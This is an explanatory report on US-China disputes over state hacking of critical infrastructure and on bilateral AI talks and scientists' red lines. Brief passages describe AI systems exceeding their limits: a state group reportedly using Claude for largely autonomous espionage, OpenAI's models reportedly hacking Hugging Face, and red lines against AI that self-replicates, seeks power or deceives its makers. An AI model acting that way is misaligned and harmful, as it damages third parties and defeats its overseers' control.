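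CVERC also reproduced documents from the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spying service. They describe more than 50,000 pieces of spyware worldwide, and network equipment that the NSA intercepted on its way to foreign buyers and fitted with backdoors. CVERC pointed out that the NSA itself used the word "pre-position" for this. Risky Biz News' *China says the US is framing other countries for espionage operations* observes that CVERC relied heavily on old leaks from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. Such documents are good evidence of American spying, but not of who broke into American water utilities. The American security company SentinelOne, in *China's Influence Ops*, thinks CVERC wanted to stir up debate over Section 702 and draw attention away from Chinese espionage in Europe.

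In April, CVERC said American officials had hastily blamed China for the work of a real gang, but by October it was calling Volt Typhoon an American deception. Mao used both explanations in her reply that month.

### What outsiders can check

There is good evidence for the break-ins. Microsoft, Secureworks, Bitdefender and other companies have reported incidents that they attribute to Volt Typhoon, and the agencies published technical clues that defenders can look for in their own networks. The link to the Chinese state is much harder to check. In the advisory, the agencies describe at length what the hackers did, but they do not explain how they know who employs them. CVERC reasonably made the same complaint about the 2023 documents. The agencies also inferred the hackers' purpose, though the hackers' behaviour supports that inference fairly well.

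Chinese military and academic writers have openly argued for stronger offensive capabilities against the US power grid, and some have modelled attacks on it, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Grid Operators Maintain Offensive Cyber Programs*. Their articles are circumstantial evidence that some writers are interested in such attacks and that the government tolerates the discussion, but they do not link anyone to a particular intrusion.

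Anyone can repeat the VirusTotal searches by China's CVERC and read the leaked documents it quotes, but outsiders cannot interview its 50 experts or its source at ThreatMon.

### The Geneva meeting of December 2024

Chinese officials came close to admitting the intrusions at a secret cyber meeting in Geneva in December 2024, according to the Wall Street Journal. The Chinese and American governments had held talks on AI there seven months earlier. The newspaper's unnamed sources said the Chinese delegation had linked years of intrusions at ports, water utilities and airports to growing American support for Taiwan, in an account the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes in *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*. The remarks were "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", but most of the Americans present took them as a tacit admission. SecurityWeek adds that American officials thought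 the intrusions were meant to scare the United States away from getting involved. According to The Western Journal, the Wall Street Journal identified the speaker as Wang Lei, the foreign ministry's cyber coordinator.

China's Foreign Ministry issued its denial in April 2025, in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on U.S. Media’s Distorted and False Report* (2025). Spokesperson Lin Jian called the U.S. media report "complete disinformation" and said China had rejected the Volt Typhoon accusation on various occasions and briefed the Americans on its investigations. But he also said China had told Washington not to use cyber issues to interfere in China's internal affairs, and that any attempt to use Taiwan to contain China would fail.

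So by the ministry's own account, China brought up Taiwan when it discussed cyber issues with Washington. Wang had done so publicly at the UN two months earlier, when he asked whether the United States was preparing to intervene by force in the Taiwan Strait. American officials could have heard a remark like that as a confession even if the Chinese delegation considered it a routine protest. Without a transcript, the press account is evidence of how American officials understood Wang, but it is not a Chinese admission.

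### Later accusations

Salt Typhoon is the name for hackers whom the United States and its allies accuse of large-scale spying, mainly through telecommunications networks. In August 2025, agencies from several countries, including Spain, warned that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had been targeting networks worldwide since at least 2021. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the US Ganging up with Allies* (2025), Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied, citing American media, that the hackers had used a "backdoor" that US intelligence had built to eavesdrop on American citizens. Guo was criticizing American security, and he assumed that somebody had broken in but did not suggest who.

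In July 2026, the United States and Paraguay said they had found an intrusion linked to China in Paraguayan government systems. Lin urged other countries not to serve as Washington's "geopolitical tools", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. using "cybersecurity" to smear China* (2026).

The US Justice Department (2026) made a more detailed accusation in August. It said a group called QTFY, employed by a company in Nanjing, had hacked NASA, the Federal Reserve, the Department of Energy and the Senate, among others. Lin replied that the statement "lacks evidence and confuses right and wrong" (Feng, 2026, *China rejects US cyber smear*).

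On 8 October, the Justice Department (2026) accused hackers working for Integrity Technology Group, a company with Chinese government contracts, of scanning and sometimes breaking into critical infrastructure in the United States and elsewhere. AsiaOne's *US announces effort to disrupt hacking infrastructure* (2026) reports that American officials seized seven internet domains. Mao's reply, as reported in China Daily's *China urges US to build stable cyberspace relations* (2026), did not address the company or its contracts. Outsiders have more information about the QTFY and Integrity cases because the Justice Department unsealed court documents. However, those documents contain only the US government's allegations, and a court order to seize a domain is not a conviction.

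The most recent accusation is a forecast by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that China is "highly likely" to use AI frequently for hacking by 2028. On 4 November 2026, Mao objected to the "speculative language" and accused Britain of recycling old claims about cyberattacks to hold back Chinese AI, according to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026). She called AI-related cyber risks a common challenge and asked for new international rules under the UN. Her complaint about speculation is partly fair, since nobody can yet test a forecast for 2028. Her proposal repeats Wang's from May and is no more specific.

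The table compares the arguments in these replies, going by the ministry's own texts or state media reports.

| Accusation and date of reply | Opposes hacking | Political or financial motive | Ransomware gang | US is the real attacker | Offers talks or new rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volt Typhoon, October 2024 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Salt Typhoon, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes, about Volt Typhoon | Yes | No |
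| Paraguay, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| QTFY, August 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Integrity Technology Group, October 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | Only a hint ("double standards") | Yes |
| British forecast on AI, November 2026 | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |

In November 2025, the American company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to run an espionage campaign with little human involvement. The subject came up indirectly in March 2026, when a Chinese reporter asked Mao about talks between the Pentagon and AI companies on automated reconnaissance of China's power grids. The reporter quoted an unnamed source who called the plan "a response to what's coming out of China". Mao did not address that remark, but said that the United States had been attacking and pre-positioning in China's critical infrastructure "even before the development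 of AI" (China's Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026)).

### China's accusations against the United States

The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *MFA Coordinator for Cyber and Digital Affairs Wang Lei Exercised Right* (2025) records the counter-accusations China made at the UN in February 2025. Wang accused the US government of attacking Chinese telecommunications, finance and transport through two hacking groups, which China labels APT-C-39 and APT-C-40. He called Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, the first well-known cyberattack on another country's critical infrastructure. He also asked whether the United States would declare that it had never pre-positioned itself in other countries' infrastructure. He had made the same point in an interview translated in Geopolitechs' *China's Top Cyber Diplomat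 Pushes Back Against U.S. Cyberattack Accusations*: "please meet your own standards before demanding from others".

China's most prominent counter-accusation is that the NSA hacked the National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's standard time. Phone networks, banks and power grids need accurate time, so tampering with it could do widespread harm. In October 2025, the Ministry of State Security said it had solid evidence of the intrusion. Lin said in August 2026 that the NSA had also pre-positioned the means to disrupt the centre, and that Washington had never responded. As with Volt Typhoon, outsiders largely have to take an intelligence service's word for who was responsible.

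Other Chinese accusations are about spying. Beijing Review (2025) describes a 2024 operation in which American hackers allegedly entered more than 300 devices at communications and satellite internet companies and took sensitive data. Feng quotes an expert who says a group called NightEagle steals emails from Chinese AI, semiconductor and defence organisations. The company 360 also told Feng that North American groups had attacked energy, telecommunications and transport operators in 2025, but did not name the victims.

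Evidence of American hacking does not clear China, since both countries could be doing similar things. But the counter-accusations show that China objects to hidden access to another country's infrastructure. Although China's UN texts do not plainly forbid such access, Lin condemned it as dangerous when the NSA was the suspect.

When Wang accused an unnamed country in May 2026 of openly claiming to have damaged infrastructure through cyber operations, he almost certainly meant the United States. American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, and President Trump said the lights of Caracas had gone off thanks to "a certain expertise". Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) reported that former officials and security experts saw several signs of a military cyber operation. General Dan Caine, the top US military officer,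 included Cyber Command among the forces that had helped "create a pathway" for the raid, as quoted in *Layered Ambiguity*, from the British defence think tank RUSI. Officials later told the New York Times that cyberattacks had cut the power and disabled air defence radars, according to SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack’s Role in Maduro Capture Blackout*.

It is less certain that a cyberattack caused the blackout. CyberScoop notes that Trump never mentioned one and later credited a "discombobulator". Brumfield's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* describes photographs and videos from Caracas that show serious physical damage to at least three substations. "Openly claimed" is therefore somewhat too strong for Venezuela.

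Wang may instead have meant Iran, or both cases. The Heritage Foundation's *Iran Previews China’s Cyber Playbook* quotes Caine as saying that space and cyber operations had "effectively disrupted communications and sensor networks" there. That is a more open claim, and most definitions of critical infrastructure include communications. Wang concluded that someone had broken the taboo on cyber warfare, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs repeated this in its July position paper, again without naming the United States.

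## What have Chinese officials and scientists agreed with foreign counterparts on AI?

Chinese officials have agreed with the United States to hold talks on AI, to set up a channel for AI incidents, and to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. None of these agreements bans AI attacks on infrastructure. In 2024, some of China's best-known scientists went further and signed a statement that set a red line on autonomous cyberattacks, but it commits only the people who signed it.

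### Geneva, May 2024

The US and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to them. *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) is the American summary of the talks. A Chinese foreign ministry department published its own summary as a social media post. Geopolitechs reproduces the post in Chinese and English.

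The summaries list the same participants. China sent officials from its foreign, science and industry ministries, its economic planner, its internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The Americans came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. The summaries list no defence ministry or intelligence agency from either side, the bodies most likely to carry out a cyberattack.

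Each government left the other's complaint out of its summary. Watson wrote that the United States had raised "concerns over the misuse of AI, including by the PRC". Keaten and Chan (2024), in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*, point out that she did not say what misuse she meant, and mention China's surveillance system and some American lawmakers' worries about deepfakes. She could also have meant hacking, since the fullest accusation about Volt Typhoon was only three months old. China protested against American "restrictions and pressure" on its AI industry. It had complained before about the Commerce Department's export controls on advanced chips.

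The American and Chinese sides agreed that AI brings both opportunities and risks, but they signed nothing. Carnegie Endowment (2026) attributes this to mismatched delegations. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. This slightly oversimplifies the difference, because China's technical ministries also took part, although a diplomat led the Chinese side.

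### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the only specific limit on AI that both presidents endorsed. It resembles a red line because it rejects a single use of AI in all circumstances. But it is a political statement with no treaty behind it and no way to check compliance.

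The statement is also narrow, covering only the decision to launch. Either country could use AI to break into the other's early warning network or power grid without violating it. A separate, much angrier meeting in Geneva the following month dealt with cyber operations.

### From Beijing to Washington, 2026

The next government talks on AI came under President Trump, who visited Beijing in May 2026. During the visit, his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides would discuss "guardrails" for AI (The Sun Daily, *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks*, 2026). Clawdbytes (2026), a digest of an American television report, describes the aim as keeping the most advanced models away from non-state actors, and attributes the urgency to the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos. It also calls the result a safety "protocol", which goes beyond anything either government announced.

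Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the Chinese and US leaders had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence", as quoted in The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted at the time that the White House had not yet formally confirmed it.

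In July, Quartz (2026) relayed a Reuters report that China wanted technical rather than political talks and needed about a month to decide which ministries to send. If the report is right, Beijing's approach had changed since the 2024 Geneva talks, at least as the Carnegie Endowment describes them.

The first exchange took place in New York in September, when Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng. It was part of the eighth round of trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security (Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). That wording could easily cover an AI attack on a power grid. But the two sides were discussing AI in the same forum as tariffs, and Roytburg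 reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests that week, so the dispute from Geneva remained unresolved.

Xi then made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, and both governments published lists of results. AI is item seven of eight in the list from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The two sides agreed to set up an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", hold the next exchange in November, and establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents.

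The White House's list, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), has nearly the same passage, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House version calls the technology "super intelligence" or "SI", Trump's preferred name, and says the next exchange will take place "by" November. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use the new name, but China's text uses "AI" throughout. Neither government's passage on AI mentions cyberattacks or infrastructure, or defines an incident.

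Trump and Xi publicly described their countries' positions on AI differently, and neither proposed prohibiting anything. On the morning of 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Hours later, Xi stood next to him and said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

### What the incident channel could do

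In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the channel should allow each government to promptly warn the other about a serious incident involving its own models. He said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to maintain human oversight (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). The governments also plan to compare their testing methods, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

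Such a channel would be most useful after an accident. Roytburg reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. If the victim had been a Chinese water utility, Beijing might well have suspected the US government. A quick call from Washington could have prevented a misunderstanding, if Beijing believed it. Wang Lei had warned of this kind of misjudgement in May.

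The channel would help much less with a deliberate attack, since a government that had ordered one would be unlikely to report it. The victim could use the channel to complain or demand an explanation, but Chinese and American officials can already do that, and did so in 2024.

It is also unclear how the channel would work. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would follow an alert. The November exchange had not yet taken place when the article appeared on the 17th, and it is unclear whether the two sides met before the end of the month. In October, a Bloomberg reporter asked when the dialogue would first meet, and Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning told the reporter to ask the responsible department, according to the news site Wallstreetcn.

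The announced agenda does not include attacks on infrastructure. The subject could still come up through testing, because American and British government testers already check advanced models for hacking ability. A shared view of which abilities are dangerous would be useful, but it would not set rules for how either government may use them.

China does not want the bilateral talks to replace wider talks. When a reporter asked whether the bilateral talks were enough to govern AI worldwide, Guo replied that the UN should remain the main channel (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). In July 2026, China also launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg describes it as a way for developing countries to share in AI, which is a different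 purpose from limiting its use in conflict.

### The scientists' red line on cyberattacks

Prominent Chinese figures and foreign counterparts have together called for a red line on AI cyberattacks in only one text, the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It came from scientists who met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, at the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The statement has five red lines. One is that AI must never be able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". The other four concern AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, seeks power, helps to design weapons of mass destruction, or deceives its makers about such abilities.

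The red line limits what a system can do, so a developer would cross it by building a capable enough system, even if nobody used it in an attack. It is stricter in that respect than norm 13(f), which applies only to conduct.

The word "autonomously" makes the red line looser. The scientists did not define the term, but on an ordinary reading it excludes operations in which human hackers pick the target and direct an AI tool, even if the tool carries out most of the operation. Many AI-enabled cyberattacks would therefore fall outside the line. The harm must also be serious, with no figure given, although a city-wide blackout would surely qualify.

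The statement does not mention infrastructure or states in this red line. The same limit applies to AI systems used by armies and criminals, and it protects power grids no more than banks or online shops.

In the three power company cases, an AI system that cuts the power by itself crosses the red line. AI-assisted spying usually doesn't, because humans are in charge and stolen plans may cause no serious loss. Hidden access that nobody uses doesn't cause serious loss either. But if the intruder is an AI system that could cause the blackout without further human help, the system itself crosses the line before anyone loses power.

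The scientists also proposed ways to enforce the red lines. Governments would register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines, and countries whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. No government has adopted this scheme. Xi's government, which rejects American calls to slow down, would find the audit especially hard to accept.

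### The London statement of April 2026

Two years later, the scientists returned to cyberattacks when they met at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. In their statement, which Tsinghua AIR published in both languages, they predict that non-state actors "with minimal capacity" will gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year, creating "unprecedented risks to critical infrastructure and national security". Their examples are attacks that shut down hospitals, water supplies, the electrical grid, financial markets or air traffic control. They consider some damage likely whatever governments do now.

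The statement calls on governments to strengthen critical systems and develop their own capacity to test AI for hacking ability. Above an agreed threshold, developers would have to test a model before release and delay it if necessary, under a "legal compact" and not just a voluntary promise. Defenders would get early access to repair flaws first, and developers would check the identity of anyone using the most dangerous models. Countries would share signs of AI-enabled attacks. The statement also calls for long-term spending on safer software and makes parallel proposals on biological weapons.

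The London text contains no red lines. The scientists had wanted in Beijing for no AI system to be able to carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. By the London meeting, they assumed that models with advanced hacking abilities exist, and asked who should be allowed to use them and when. This is a retreat from a ban, though a realistic response to two years of progress.

The scientists say that the United States and China have "a particular responsibility for coordination", but they want the two countries to coordinate against threats from non-state actors. In the English original, these include individuals, criminal groups and "other non-governmental entities" that intend to misuse AI and are able to, while the official Chinese translation refers to actors without government authorisation (未经政府授权). A private company that hacks under a government contract could therefore be a non-state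 actor under the English definition but not the Chinese one. American prosecutors describe several of the Chinese groups they accuse as companies of this kind.

The restriction makes agreement easier because both governments want to keep terrorists and criminals away from such models, and neither would have to give up its own operations. It also means that the statement, despite its warnings about power grids, does not ask any state to stop attacking or infiltrating them.

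### Who signed, and how much influence they have

The Chinese signatories of the Beijing statement include senior academics, a former diplomat and people who run AI companies. The table shows the main signatories' posts, mostly as listed on the IDAIS website.

| Signatory | Post |
|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Computer scientist and dean at Tsinghua University; China's only winner of the Turing Award |
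| Zhang Yaqin | Dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research; former president of Baidu |
| Xue Lan | Dean of Tsinghua's Schwarzman College; adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet |
| Fu Ying | Former vice minister of foreign affairs |
| Zeng Yi | Director of an AI ethics centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences; member of a UN advisory body on AI |
| Huang Tiejun | Chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence |
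| Zhang Peng | Founder and chief executive of Zhipu AI |
| Li Hang | Head of research at ByteDance |
| Tian Tian | Chief executive of RealAI |

These scientists have access to the government. On the second day in Beijing, they presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organiser, IDAIS, which did not name the officials. The scientists met senior officials again after a July 2025 dialogue in Shanghai, at which they called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" and an international body to support them.

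Several signatories also lead the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which began work in February 2025 at an AI summit in Paris. It presents itself as China's counterpart to the government AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere. Fu Ying is its main public spokesperson, and Yao, Xue and Zeng are among its leaders, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. An official at China's economic planning agency has publicly confirmed that the government backs it.

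Some of the scientists' ideas have spread through CnAISDA. Its founding document calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, which the scientists had discussed at their Venice dialogue five months earlier. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, see a speech by Xi as a sign that CnAISDA may be influencing China's leaders. Xi's remark about "loss of control" in July 2026 may be another sign, though he could have taken the phrase from many other places.

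But Singer and colleagues also conclude that CnAISDA's main job is to represent China abroad, and that the government probably supports it mostly because it wants to take part in international discussions. The association is a network of existing institutions and, unlike its British and American counterparts, does not test models itself. In 2025 it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. The lack of a Chinese website suggests that the association does not aim to change policy at home, since it would then presumably want Chinese officials and companies to read about it.

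Singer and colleagues proposed that an early test of its domestic influence would be whether China's leaders made concrete safety commitments at the July 2025 Shanghai conference. They made none, and the government's action plan, released there one day after the scientists' meeting ended, contained no red lines. The plan's drafters had presumably finished before they could read the new statement, but the Beijing red lines had been public for 16 months.

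At the conference, Chinese companies renewed, under CnAISDA's name, a set of voluntary safety commitments. Seventeen companies had signed the original version in December 2024, but DeepSeek, one of the best known, did not sign the renewed version. According to AI Frontiers, none of the Chinese companies that had signed similar international commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them.

So far, the evidence suggests that these experts represent China abroad more than they shape its rules. But they may do more than repeat the government's position. The London statement, which Yao and Zhang Yaqin supported, singles out open-weight models as a reason to delay releases, because developers cannot recall a model once anyone can download it. Xi has made open-source AI a centrepiece of his diplomacy, so a spokesman for official policy would have had good reason to leave out the warning about open-weight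 models.

American policy has made it harder for these scientists to work with foreign colleagues. In March 2025, the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which bars Americans from trading with it or transferring technology to it. The academy belongs to CnAISDA, and the academy's chairman signed the red lines. The listing does not forbid scientists to talk, but according to AI Frontiers it will probably deter some of them, because it is unclear when a technical conversation about AI becomes a transfer of technology.
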